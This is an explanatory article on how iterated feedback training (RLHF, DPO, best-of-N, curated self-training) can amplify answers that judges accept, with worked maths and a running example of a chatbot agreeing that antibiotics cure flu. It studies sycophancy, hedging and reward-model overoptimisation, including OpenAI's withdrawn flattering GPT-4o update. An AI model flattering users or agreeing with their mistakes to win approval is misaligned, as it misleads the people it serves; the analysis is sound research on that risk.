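# Does the answer that meets least resistance get reinforced most? Selection dynamics in iterated feedback training of language models

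## How do language models learn from what people accept?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, which they call pretraining. After pretraining, a model does little except continue whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a large pretrained model given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3, which developers trained further from the same base model, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

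This further training is called post-training. Developers sample answers from the model, find out which ones people or automated judges accept, and adjust the model to produce more answers like those. A reader may accept an answer because it is right, or accept it without checking because nothing in it gives cause to object. If training rewards both kinds of acceptance equally, the answers that are easiest to accept could become more common relative to accurate ones, and increasingly so each time developers repeat the process.

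### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user with the flu finds some leftover antibiotics and asks a chatbot how many days to take them, adding that antibiotics kill the flu virus. Antibiotics act on bacteria, not viruses. The model can correct the user and explain that the pills will not help. It can hedge by replying that doctors do prescribe antibiotics to some people with flu and that a pharmacist can advise on the dose. This is true, since flu sometimes brings on a bacterial infection, but it leaves the mistake uncorrected. Or the model can agree and give a number of days.

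A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and researchers call this distribution the policy. Suppose that in 100 samples the model corrects the user 60 times, hedges 25 times and agrees 15 times. Judges or users react to samples like these, and developers turn the reactions into a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour, so that high-reward answers become more probable. The developers release the new version, and its users supply the next batch of reactions.

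*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after withdrawing a flattering update to its GPT-4o model, describes much the same cycle at OpenAI. (Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user who should be corrected.) The company rates sampled responses on several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like them. It then tries a promising candidate model on a small number of users before general release. It made five major updates this way in the year after GPT-4o's launch in ChatGPT. Makers of programming tools have tightened the cycle further. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes putting versions of a coding model in front of real users, using their responses as rewards and shipping an improved version.

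### From reactions to an updated model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. People, or a stronger model, write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers word by word. Lambert puts the size of this stage at about 10,000 examples in OpenAI's early InstructGPT recipe and about a million, mostly machine-written, in Tülu 3. Because SFT is imitation, what people accept affects the model only through the choice of which answers it imitates.

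For many prompts nobody can write down a rule that scores answers. There is no formula for a good poem about a goldfish, to use Lambert's case. People can still say which of two poems they prefer, and choosing is far easier than writing. Developers therefore collect such choices and train a reward model, a second model that outputs a score for any answer. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

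P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. If they are equal, each answer has an even chance of winning. If r(A) is higher by 0.5, A wins 62% of the time. A difference of 1 raises this to 73%, and a difference of 2 to 88%. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) interpret the formula as a model of a noisy judge, who usually but not always picks the better answer. The predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of them. A reward therefore has no zero that marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable, or between true and false.

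In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward the higher scores. Left alone, it would chase them anywhere. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood after SFT, and maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, reference policy)

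The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far two distributions differ. It averages, over the new policy's answers, the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. With β = 1, doubling an answer's probability reduces the objective by 0.69 units of reward each time that answer appears; with β = 10, the reduction is a tenth of that. A larger β therefore means more optimisation pressure, as in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). Lambert and many others use β for the penalty itself, so in their formulas a larger β means less pressure. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and keeps answers varied. The trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution, which reweights the reference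 policy by reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. For each pair of answers, it raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with both measured against the reference policy. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round get more weight. Lambert points out that the probabilities of both answers often fall during DPO, the loser's by more, so the winning answer does not necessarily become more common.

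In best-of-N selection, the model generates N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. This selection doesn't change the model's weights, but developers can also fine-tune the model on the top-scoring answers, a method known as rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful versions draw 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

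### What counts as acceptance

All of these methods need some record that people accepted an answer rather than resisting it. The record takes several forms, each of which leaves out some information.

- Paired comparisons show a judge two answers to the same prompt. Some of Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale running from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, then reduced it to win or lose before training the reward model. The strength of the preference drops out. So does any verdict on truth: as Lambert stresses, the chosen answer is often only the better of the two on offer, and both may be wrong.
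- Thumbs up and thumbs down rate one answer with nothing beside it. Kaufmann and colleagues note that single ratings lack any anchor, which makes it hard for people to stay consistent. Users who click neither button leave no rating at all. OpenAI still finds the signal "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.
- Kept edits come from tools that propose text or code. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a worked example for coding assistants, a press of the Tab key counts as acceptance. Ten seconds without one, or any other edit, counts as rejection. The training uses that signal directly, with no reward model. A bug that surfaces next week is not in the data.
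- A/B tests give a new version to a small share of users and compare totals, such as ratings and patterns of use. They judge versions rather than answers, so a change for the worse on one kind of prompt can vanish in the average.
- Automated judges are language models that compare or score answers. They are cheap and tireless, but no user's reaction enters the record, and they have tastes of their own. Lambert mentions a known leaning in GPT-4 toward long answers and toward text that resembles its own.

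The choice of what to measure can change what a product becomes. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first tuned its coding assistant Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It later realised that focusing heavily on this rate could favour many short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept. GitHub now also reports how many characters programmers accept and then keep, which is a better measure but still one of acceptance.

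### The least resisted answer

Short Copilot suggestions are one example of a least resisted answer, which is the answer to a prompt that whoever gives feedback is least likely to reject, correct or challenge. In a paired comparison, this is the answer most likely to win, which under the Bradley-Terry model is the one with the highest reward. When the feedback is thumbs ratings or kept edits, the least resisted answer can differ from the one people like best. For example, a bland reply may get no thumbs up or down, while a blunt and useful one gets many of both.

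Which answer meets least resistance depends on who is judging. Of the three replies about antibiotics, a pharmacist would probably resist the correction least. The user who asked may well prefer to hear a number of days. A hired rater with two minutes per item and no medical knowledge might accept the hedge because it sounds careful and says nothing false. If raters as a group pick agreement over correction 62 times in 100, a reward model that fits their choices will score agreement 0.5 higher, and training will treat that gap like any other difference in quality.

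Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who writes the prompt also rates the replies than when someone else does, because a writer with a mistaken belief will tend to favour the answer that repeats it. Lambert lists the choice between the two arrangements among the open questions of data collection. Separate raters make a conversation of several turns hard to run, because its author cannot choose which reply to continue from.

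### Judge bias and reward-model error

When a trained model tells the flu patient how many days to take the pills, the fault may lie with the judges or with the reward model. The judges may have accepted a false answer. This is judge bias, the gap between what judges accept and what is accurate. Or the judges may have preferred the correction, but the reward model learned something else from their choices, such as that replies with a confident number tend to win. This is reward-model error, the gap between what the reward model scores highly and what the judges would accept.

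Shapira and colleagues isolate judge bias by analysing an ideal reward model, which has unlimited data and capacity and reproduces the judges' choices exactly. If the judges tend to favour agreeing answers over correcting ones, the reward model will have the same bias, even with no malfunction.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) uses the reverse arrangement. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stands in for the human judges, and much smaller reward models are trained on its judgments. After a single round of data collection, a policy pushed far from its starting point scored below zero on the large model. The small reward model had been trained only on answers from the original policy, and the new policy's answers were unlike those. When the large model judged the newer answers in each round, the gap between the small and large models' scores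 narrowed, though some of it remained after four rounds.

This result is encouraging only about reward-model error. The experiment treats the large model's verdict as correct by definition, so it cannot detect judge bias. More data makes a reward model match its judges more closely, including their mistakes. A loop like RLinf's trains directly on key presses without a reward model, so it avoids reward-model error, but the policy still learns any bias in the key presses.

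### Continual and restarted training

After fresh verdicts are collected, the next round of training can start from the previous round's model (continual training) or from the same initial model, with only data carried over (restarted training). Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) use both in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, in experiments on whether traits such as sycophancy grow when models learn from their own outputs. In the restarted version, they fine-tune the initial model on a dataset, sample new text from the result, discard that model, and fine-tune the initial model again on the new text. The continual version uses DPO. The previous round's model supplies the preferred answers, the initial model supplies the rejected ones, and training resumes from the previous round's model.

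Under restarted training, a small drift toward agreement survives only if it shows up in the sampled text, or in the judgements on it, and is then learned again. Under continual training, it stays in the weights unless something removes it. The reference policy may also move. In the continual runs of Roe and colleagues, each round's penalty measures departure from that round's own starting point, so a series of small steps, each within its allowance, can end far from the original model. Wolf and colleagues also try a compromise that starts each round from a blend of the previous round's starting point and its trained policy.

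Companies differ in whether they restart training each round or continue from the previous model, and they publish little about it. Anthropic restarted its early assistant from the SFT model in every round, as Wolf and colleagues note. OpenAI describes its updates as starting from a pretrained base model, which sounds like restarting with newer data. Cursor, the company behind Composer, uses a rapid cycle that looks closer to continual training.

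### Where acceptance and accuracy coincide

The least resisted answer is not obviously a bad one. Programmers delete code that does not run. Many readers know that antibiotics do nothing for flu, and they will mark down a reply that contradicts this. Where people reject wrong answers for being wrong, training on acceptance rewards accuracy.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it. They added pressure from a mistaken user to factual questions and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. Publicly available reward models then scored the replies. The reward gap, Δ, is the average reward of the agreeing replies minus that of the correcting ones. It was positive on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, so the correcting replies scored higher on average for most prompts.

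The scores come from reward models, not people, so they mix judge bias with reward-model error. The replies were also written on instruction, and a model's ordinary agreeing replies might be more or less persuasive. Still, if the figure is about right, mild pressure toward reward makes a model more truthful on most such prompts and less truthful on a large minority, and the net effect depends on how far the policy moves on each.

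## Which answer gains most from one round of training?

How far training moves the policy on a prompt depends on each answer's initial probability, its reward and the optimisation pressure β. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty, these quantities determine every answer's new probability.

### The trained policy

Think of probability as a stock that training can shift from one answer to another. Shifting a little of it onto an answer adds that answer's reward to the objective. It also costs (1/β) × log(new share / old share), plus a constant that is the same for all answers. At the best policy no shift can help, so reward minus cost must be equal across all answers. Solving for the new share gives

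new share = old share × exp(β × reward) / Z

Training multiplies each answer's old share, which is its share under the reference (or base) policy, by a weight, exp(β × reward). It then divides by the average weight Z so that the new shares sum to one.

Shapira and colleagues prove that every other policy scores lower on the objective than the policy given by the formula, by 1/β times its KL divergence from that policy. They assume that the probability of each answer can be adjusted freely, which isn't true in a neural network. They regard the formula as the target that common algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approach if developers run them for long enough on a flexible enough model.

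Take the flu patient again, with a model that corrects the mistake in 50% of samples, hedges in 45% and agrees in 5%. The judges lean toward agreement, so the rewards are 0, 0.4 and 1. With β = 1, one round gives:

| | Correct | Hedge | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Reward | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Weight | 1 | 1.49 | 2.72 |
| Share × weight | 0.500 | 0.671 | 0.136 |
| Share after (divided by Z = 1.307) | 38.2% | 51.4% | 10.4% |
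| Change in percentage points | −11.8 | +6.4 | +5.4 |
| Growth factor | 0.76 | 1.14 | 2.08 |

In one round of training, the share of answers that agree doubles, while the share that hedge grows by only a seventh. Hedging still gains more percentage points because it started nine times as common, and its gain accounts for over half of the share that correcting loses.

The growth factor, exp(β × reward) / Z, rises with reward, so the answer with the highest reward always has the highest growth factor, but it doesn't always gain the most percentage points. With β = 2, agreeing gains 14.7 points and hedging gains 8.5. With β = 5, agreeing reaches 66% and hedging drops to 30%, below its starting share, because the average reward has risen past 0.4.

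### From answers to traits

Usually the interest is in some trait of the answers, such as whether they agree with the user, how long they are or whether they are true. Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues covers any trait that can be given a number:

change in average trait = Cov(trait, exp(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the base policy's answers, is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to have larger weights. To check this on agreement, we score agreeing replies 1 and the others 0. The covariance is then 0.0706, and dividing it by 1.307 gives 0.054, which matches the 5.4 points in the table.

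Training can change how common a trait is even if the judges don't care about it. Suppose every hedge mentions a pharmacist and no other reply does. Mentions of pharmacists then rise by 6.4 points. Accuracy likewise rises or falls with the rewards of the answers that happen to be accurate.

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the theorem takes a simpler form. Let p be the share of agreeing replies before training. Then

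change in p = p(1−p) × (average weight of agreeing replies − average weight of the rest) / Z

The sign depends only on which group has the larger average weight. Shapira and colleagues use this to design a penalty on agreement that makes the two averages equal.

The factor p(1−p) is largest when the model is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always does the same thing. Take two replies whose rewards differ by 1, with β = 1. If the model agrees half the time before training, it agrees 73% of the time afterwards. If it starts at 1%, it ends at 2.7%. In both cases the log-odds of agreeing, log(p / (1−p)), rise by 1. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is almost immune to this effect. This condition is hard to meet, because a model may know that antibiotics do nothing for flu and still waver when a patient insists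 that they do. The immunity also weakens as β grows. With β = 5 the log-odds rise by 5, and the model that agreed 1% of the time now agrees 60% of the time.

Some experimental evidence suggests that near-certainty stalls training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes coding models given different amounts of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. With more fine-tuning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's outputs became less varied, and its later improvement peaked at step 50 instead of step 250. The version that solved the most problems on the first try before reinforcement learning performed worst afterward. The versions of a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept their order, so the reversal does not happen with every model.

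### Weak pressure

When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward. The change in a trait is then about β times its covariance with the reward itself. With two groups it is about

β × p(1−p) × Δ

where Δ is the reward gap, here between agreeing replies and all others. If Δ is positive, a little training makes the model agree more. Theorem 2 extends this to a whole set of prompts. If the covariance, averaged over the prompts, is positive, then average agreement rises for every β up to some threshold.

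The share of prompts on which Shapira and colleagues found a positive gap, 30 to 40%, is therefore not enough to predict the overall change in agreement. For example, a model might agree 2% of the time on 65 prompts with a gap of −0.5 and 30% of the time on 35 prompts with a gap of +0.5. At β = 0.1, its overall agreement would rise by about 0.3 percentage points, even though most of the gaps favour correction. This is because agreement can fall by at most 2 points on the first group but has much more room to rise on the second.

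The share of comparisons that agreement wins does not determine Δ either. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth gives such dangerous advice that it wins only 2% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, the nine score 0.41 above a correction and the tenth scores 3.89 below it, so the average gap is slightly negative. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average gap can be negative however often agreement wins, as long as it sometimes loses badly enough.

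In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the rule about signs in a setting where every answer either passes or fails. Wrong answers then have the higher average reward exactly when the checker passes them more often than right ones. They trained a small Qwen model on Python exercises with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average, and they deliberately corrupted the checker's verdicts. Accuracy rose as long as the checker still passed right programs more often than wrong ones, and fell once that reversed. In their analysis, errors short of the reversal, such as those of a merely careless judge, slow learning but do not change where it ends. A judge that favours wrong answers on a particular kind of question would still reinforce them there, because the rule applies prompt by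 prompt.

### Strong pressure

As β grows, the highest-scoring answers outweigh the rest, and a group's average reward stops being a reliable guide to whether that group gains. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing reply has reward 1 and nearly all corrections have reward 0, but a few corrections have a much higher reward. If one correction in 100 has reward 5 and the model starts out evenly split between agreeing and correcting, agreement rises to 60% at β = 0.5 and to 52% at β = 1. At β = 2 it falls to 3%, because the rare high-reward corrections now outweigh all the other replies.

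Stronger training can also turn a decrease in agreement into an increase. In the earlier example of nine ordinary agreeing replies and a dangerous tenth, suppose every correction gets reward 0. The reward gap is then slightly negative, so very weak training reduces agreement. At β = 1, however, the average weight of agreeing replies is 1.35, against 1 for corrections. A model that agreed 10% of the time before training now agrees 13% of the time, because training has discarded the dangerous reply that lowered the average reward and kept the agreeing replies that judges like.

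Strong pressure favours whichever group contains the best-scoring answers. Reward-model error matters more than under weak pressure, because a single badly overrated answer can decide the outcome.

### Best-of-N

In best-of-N selection, the number of samples N takes the place of β. Let U be the share of the base policy's answers whose reward is no higher than that of a given answer, so the best answer has U = 1 and a middling one U = 0.5. Theorem 3 is

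change in average trait = N × Cov(trait, U^(N−1))

An answer ranks first only if the other N−1 samples all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1). Unlike the exponential formula, this formula describes the procedure exactly if no two answers tie.

The replies to the flu patient do tie, since every hedge scores 0.4, but we can work out the result directly. The user sees agreement whenever at least one of the N samples agrees. With N = 4, the user sees agreement 19% of the time, a hedge 75% and a correction 6%. With N = 16, the user sees agreement 56% of the time, a hedge 44% and a correction almost never.

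Only the order of the rewards matters here, not their size. The correction with reward 5 is selected whenever it is among the samples, and it would still be selected if its reward were 1.1. With N = 16, it appears in less than 8% of sample sets, so the user nearly always sees an agreeing reply. Exponential weighting at β = 2 almost eliminated agreement with the same rewards.

Shapira and colleagues tested best-of-N on real prompts. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the reward gap, which they had measured on scripted replies, and then let a different model answer freely. As N grew, the selected replies agreed more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on the others. The gaps measured on scripted replies therefore also predicted how selection changed agreement in ordinary ones. Because the same reward model measured the gaps and selected the replies, the test doesn't show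 what people would have chosen.

### The same equations in evolution

Biologists have long used Theorem 1 under another name. The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. In the form given by Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, it is

change in average trait = Cov(w, trait) + E(w × change in trait)

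Here w is each type's growth factor (its new share divided by its old share), and E is the average over the old population. In training, w = exp(β × reward) / Z. Substituting this into the first term gives Theorem 1.

The second term covers change within a type from one generation to the next. It is zero for a fixed string of words, because a reply that agrees with the user before training would still agree afterward. It may not be zero for a loose category such as "hedges", because the hedges written after training may lean closer to agreement than the old ones did. A count of hedges would miss that change.

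Frank stresses that the Price equation is only the definition of a change in an average, rearranged. It would hold for any process at all. What makes training resemble natural selection is where the growth factors come from, and for that a better comparison is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory:

rate of change of a share = share × (reward − average reward)

Answer types that earn more than the average reward spread, and the others shrink. A lemma by Shapira and colleagues implies that raising β gradually from zero moves the policy along exactly this path, with β in place of time. The average reward in the flu example is 0.23, so agreeing initially grows at 77% per unit of β and hedging at 17%, while correcting shrinks at 23%.

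*Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez, 2025) dates the link between simple learning rules and the replicator equation to the late 1990s, and uses cross learning as its example. The learner picks an action at random and receives a reward r. It raises that action's probability by a small fraction of r times the distance left to 1, and scales the other probabilities down to match. Averaged over the random picks, each action's probability changes in proportion to its current probability times the difference between its expected reward and the average reward. This is the replicator equation, and the learner follows it if the steps are small enough.

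### What a gradient step does

Language models are not trained by multiplying shares. A network computes a score for each possible continuation, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. The plainest form of reinforcement learning, policy gradient, changes the logits in whatever direction raises average reward fastest. For a model with one logit per answer, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write the push on each logit as

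push = p × (reward − average reward)

where p is the answer's current share. For hedging this is 0.45 × 0.17, or about 0.077. For agreeing it is 0.05 × 0.77, about 0.039, and for correcting it is −0.115. Hedging gets twice the push that agreeing does, despite its much lower reward. Changing the logit of a rare answer hardly alters the average reward, so the gradient with respect to it is small.

The replicator equation would change each logit by reward minus average reward, without multiplying by the answer's probability p. The change in an answer's share already depends on how common the answer is, so policy gradient in effect counts frequency twice. With a step size of 0.1, policy gradient raises hedging from 45% to 45.44% and agreeing from 5% to 5.03%. Hedging therefore grows faster even in relative terms, by 1% against 0.6%.

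*Natural* gradient ascent, which measures each step by how much it changes the probabilities, removes the extra factor and recovers the replicator equation, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out. Rad and colleagues show that a KL penalty on each step has the same effect. The description that fits a real training run probably depends on the run's length. The common answers are ahead early on, and only a run that continues until reward and penalty balance will reach the shares in the table.

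The extra factor affects which answers survive when judges like several equally. Exponential weighting doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of such answers, but Rad and colleagues show that under GRPO without a penalty, the most common good answer eventually crowds out the other good ones. For example, if judges like two explanations of why antibiotics fail against flu equally, a model under this kind of GRPO training will keep the one it already gave more often.

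Answers that have become rare are also slow to come back. Hennes and colleagues had a policy-gradient learner play matching pennies against an opponent who showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. After the switch, the learner adapted slowly because by then it had almost stopped playing tails. An algorithm based on exponential weights adapted well. By the same logic, a model that has nearly stopped correcting people would be slow to start again if its judges later began to reward corrections.

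When a model has only two kinds of answer, policy-gradient updates raise the log-odds of the favoured kind at a rate proportional to 2p(1−p) times the reward gap, where p is the probability of the favoured kind. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests an equation of this form in the training of a large model. Before reinforcement learning began, the company measured how common a behaviour was and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. After fitting a single constant on one run, it could use the equation to predict whether a bad habit would spread or die out under different reward functions. It then changed the rewards to suppress habits such as needless formatting.

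A companion equation for the reward itself predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. A simpler forecast, based only on the starting model's best score in several tries, had a correlation of 0.46. These results come from a developer testing its own models, and the habits studied were mostly stylistic. Still, they are good evidence that selection on existing behaviour accounts for much of what reinforcement learning does.

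### Three meanings of "reinforced most"

The question of which answer a round of training reinforces most therefore has three answers, depending on the measure.

- By growth factor, it is the answer with the highest reward. In the example, agreeing grows by a factor of 2.08 and hedging by 1.14.
- By percentage points gained, an answer needs both a good reward and a large starting share. Hedging wins at β = 1, and agreeing at β = 2.
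- By the push on its logit in a plain gradient step, hedging wins by 0.077 to 0.039, however long training then goes on.

In a paired comparison, the least resisted answer is the one with the highest reward. The formula guarantees that this answer grows by the largest factor, but not that it gains the most percentage points. Growth factor is the more useful measure for someone worried about a rare and harmful reply, because the reply's share can double unnoticed while it is still rare. Percentage points are closer to what users experience. In the example, users would mostly notice vaguer answers rather than flattery.

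Correcting loses on all three measures.

### Answers that never appear

If an answer's old share is zero, its new share is also zero, whatever its reward. A language model gives every string of words at least a tiny probability, but training works from samples, so judges can't reward a frank correction that the model never produces. A reply with a 5% share will be missing from a batch of 16 samples 44% of the time, and one with a share of 1 in 10,000 will almost always be missing.

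Reflection AI wanted its model to admit ignorance. Reinforcement learning would give 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer, so declining would earn more on average than guessing whenever the model was less than half sure. But the model hardly ever declined, so the company first had to fine-tune it on examples, about two thirds of them refusals to guess and one third correct answers. It then picked questions on which the model's samples earned different rewards, since there is no training signal when every sample earns the same reward. After that, confident errors fell while accuracy on the questions the model knew stayed roughly level.

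Sampling also makes every update partly random. With 16 samples, the observed share of a reply whose true share is 5% is typically off by about five percentage points, as much as agreeing gained in the whole round. This sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Rad and colleagues compare it to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in small populations.

### Where the analogy stops

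In the replicator equation, each type has its own share, and one type affects another only by changing the average fitness. A language model's answers aren't separate in this way, because the same weights produce all of them. Training on one reply therefore also changes the probability of replies that no judge has seen. A model rewarded for correcting people about antibiotics may start correcting them about vitamins, or may become curt with everyone.

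Lambert observes that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair. When this happens, other answers to the same prompt must gain probability, so an answer can become more common even though it was never part of the comparison.

Reflection AI describes a clearer case, in which some training tasks involved a simulated user who left out necessary details, so the model had to ask follow-up questions to succeed. After training on these tasks, the model also began asking needless questions in ordinary conversation. The share of such questions in ordinary conversation and the reward they received there would not have predicted this change. The company added penalties for unnecessary questions to the reward for conversation, and the model asked them less often.

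## What happens when the rounds are repeated?

If developers repeat the same round of training many times and the judges' preferences never change, whether the effect accumulates depends on which model serves as the reference policy. Developers can keep the original model as the reference or replace it each round with the model they have just trained.

### A fixed reference and a moving one

Take a prompt on which the user is mistaken, and suppose that all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies another, with a gap of Δ between them. If we use the formula for the trained policy and divide the agreeing share by the correcting share, Z cancels:

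new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(βΔ)

One round adds βΔ to the log-odds. With a moving reference, the next round starts from the new odds and adds βΔ again, so t rounds add tβΔ.

With a fixed reference, the old odds are always those of the original model. Every round therefore has the same optimum, which is the best balance between reward and the penalty for moving away from that model. If the first round reaches this optimum, later rounds leave the shares unchanged. If the first round stops early, later rounds move the policy to the optimum but not past it.

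In this example, the model agrees 20% of the time at the start, with Δ = 0.5 and β = 1. Each round with a moving reference multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.65. The last column of the table shows the results when the judges favour correction by the same margin (Δ = −0.5).

| Rounds | Agreeing, fixed reference | Agreeing, moving reference | Agreeing, moving reference, Δ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
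| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 29% | 75% | 2% |
| 10 | 29% | 97% | 0.2% |

If the corrections are right, accuracy on these prompts is 100% minus the rate of agreement. With a moving reference and judges who favour agreement, accuracy falls from 80% to 71% in one round, to 25% in five and to 3% in ten. With a fixed reference, it drops to 71% and stays there. Repetition can also raise accuracy, which reaches 98% in five rounds when judges favour correction.

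Real judges favour correction on some prompts and agreement on others. Suppose the gap is +0.5 on 35% of prompts, in line with the measurements of Shapira and colleagues, and −0.5 on the rest, and the model starts by agreeing 20% of the time on all of them. With a moving reference, overall accuracy first rises from 80% to 81%, then falls to 78% after three rounds, 72% after five and 66% after ten. It approaches 65%, the share of prompts on which the judges favour correction. Accuracy falls overall because it can gain only 20 points on those prompts but can lose 80 on the others. A developer who checked accuracy after one round would see a small improvement and might conclude that the process was safe to repeat.

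### Many small rounds and one large one

The log-odds add up across rounds, so ten rounds at β = 1 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 10. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves this accumulation for training on automatically checked answers, provided each round reaches its exact optimum.

Over repeated rounds, the flu patient's model would therefore go through all the stages that a rising β produced. Hedging peaks at 54% in the second round, and agreement reaches 98% after ten rounds. Users would first notice the model becoming vaguer, and only later notice it agreeing with them.

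One practical advantage of small rounds is that each draws its samples from a newer model. A reply with a 1% share is missing from 85% of batches of 16 samples, so a single large round would often have no copy of it to reward. If that reply has a reward advantage of 0.5, four exact rounds raise its share to 7%, and it is then missing from only 32% of batches. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection* recommends repeated rounds when good answers are rare but present. The same process would also make a rare flattering reply more likely to be sampled.

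### Which reference developers use

Fixed and changing references are both in use. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the training methods for the Chinese models Kimi K1.5 and K2 measure each update against the current policy, and two other recent methods replace the reference periodically. The original DPO keeps a fixed reference. A related online method does too, even though it collects fresh answers from the current policy, so new data alone does not make the effects accumulate. However, *TPMM-DPO* (2026) notes that when developers run DPO in several rounds, they typically use each round's policy as the next round's reference.

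Researchers disagree about whether that is desirable. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that every such round brings the policy closer to the one that is best according to the judges' preferences. *TPMM-DPO* warns that if noisy preferences have skewed a policy, making it the reference carries the error into the next round, where it may grow. The growth law supports both views because it adds up whatever the judges reward, so the first result is reassuring only if one trusts the judges.

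Developers can also split the penalty between the original model and the previous round's model, as *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) does. If a fraction s of the penalty refers to the original model and the rewards stay constant, the total rise in log-odds approaches βΔ/s, so even a small s sets a limit. With s = 0.2, agreement in the example reaches 57% after five rounds and 70% after ten, and levels off at a high 75%.

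### When users' picks become the training data

Selection can also accumulate without any reward model or penalty. The image generator Midjourney shows four images for each request, and the user asks for a larger version of one. A public dataset, JourneyDB, collects these chosen images, and developers can train new models on them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) analyses this loop, in which a model produces K outputs, a person picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. Restarting from the same initial weights each round does not prevent the accumulation, because the picks pass the preference on to the next model.

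With K = 2 the rule is short enough to derive. Let p be the share of agreeing replies and w the probability that an agreeing reply beats a correcting one. Both replies agree with probability p², and then the pick agrees whichever one the user takes. With probability 2p(1−p) there is one of each, and the agreeing reply wins with probability w. The share of agreeing replies among the picks is therefore p² + 2p(1−p)w, which rearranges to

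p' = p[1 + (1−p)(2w−1)]

If w is one half, agreement stays the same. If w is higher, agreement grows every round, because the bracketed term is greater than 1 until p reaches 1.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.5 gives w = 0.62. Starting from 20%, agreement rises to 24% after one round, 45% after five, 74% after ten and 98% after twenty. The log-odds grow about half as fast as with a moving reference at β = 1, because many pairs contain two replies of the same kind and offer no real choice. For small gaps, one round of picking from K outputs adds roughly Δ × (K−1)/K to the log-odds, so picking from four outputs gives about three quarters of the moving-reference speed.

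Ferbach and colleagues prove what happens for any K and any number of different answers. Let r* be the highest reward that the initial model can reach. In each round the average of exp(reward) rises by at least

(K−1)/K × Var(exp(reward)) / exp(r*)

The average reward stops rising only when the variance is zero, meaning all remaining answers have the same reward. If the initial model gives the highest-reward answers some positive probability, then in the long run only those answers remain, in their original proportions to each other. For example, if two explanations of why antibiotics fail against flu tie for the highest reward, both survive, and a third with a slightly lower reward disappears.

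As K grows, the loop becomes the same as RLHF. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of picking from a very large set are equivalent to one round of RLHF with β = t. This is surprising because the model is trained only to imitate the picked answers, without any rewards or rejected answers.

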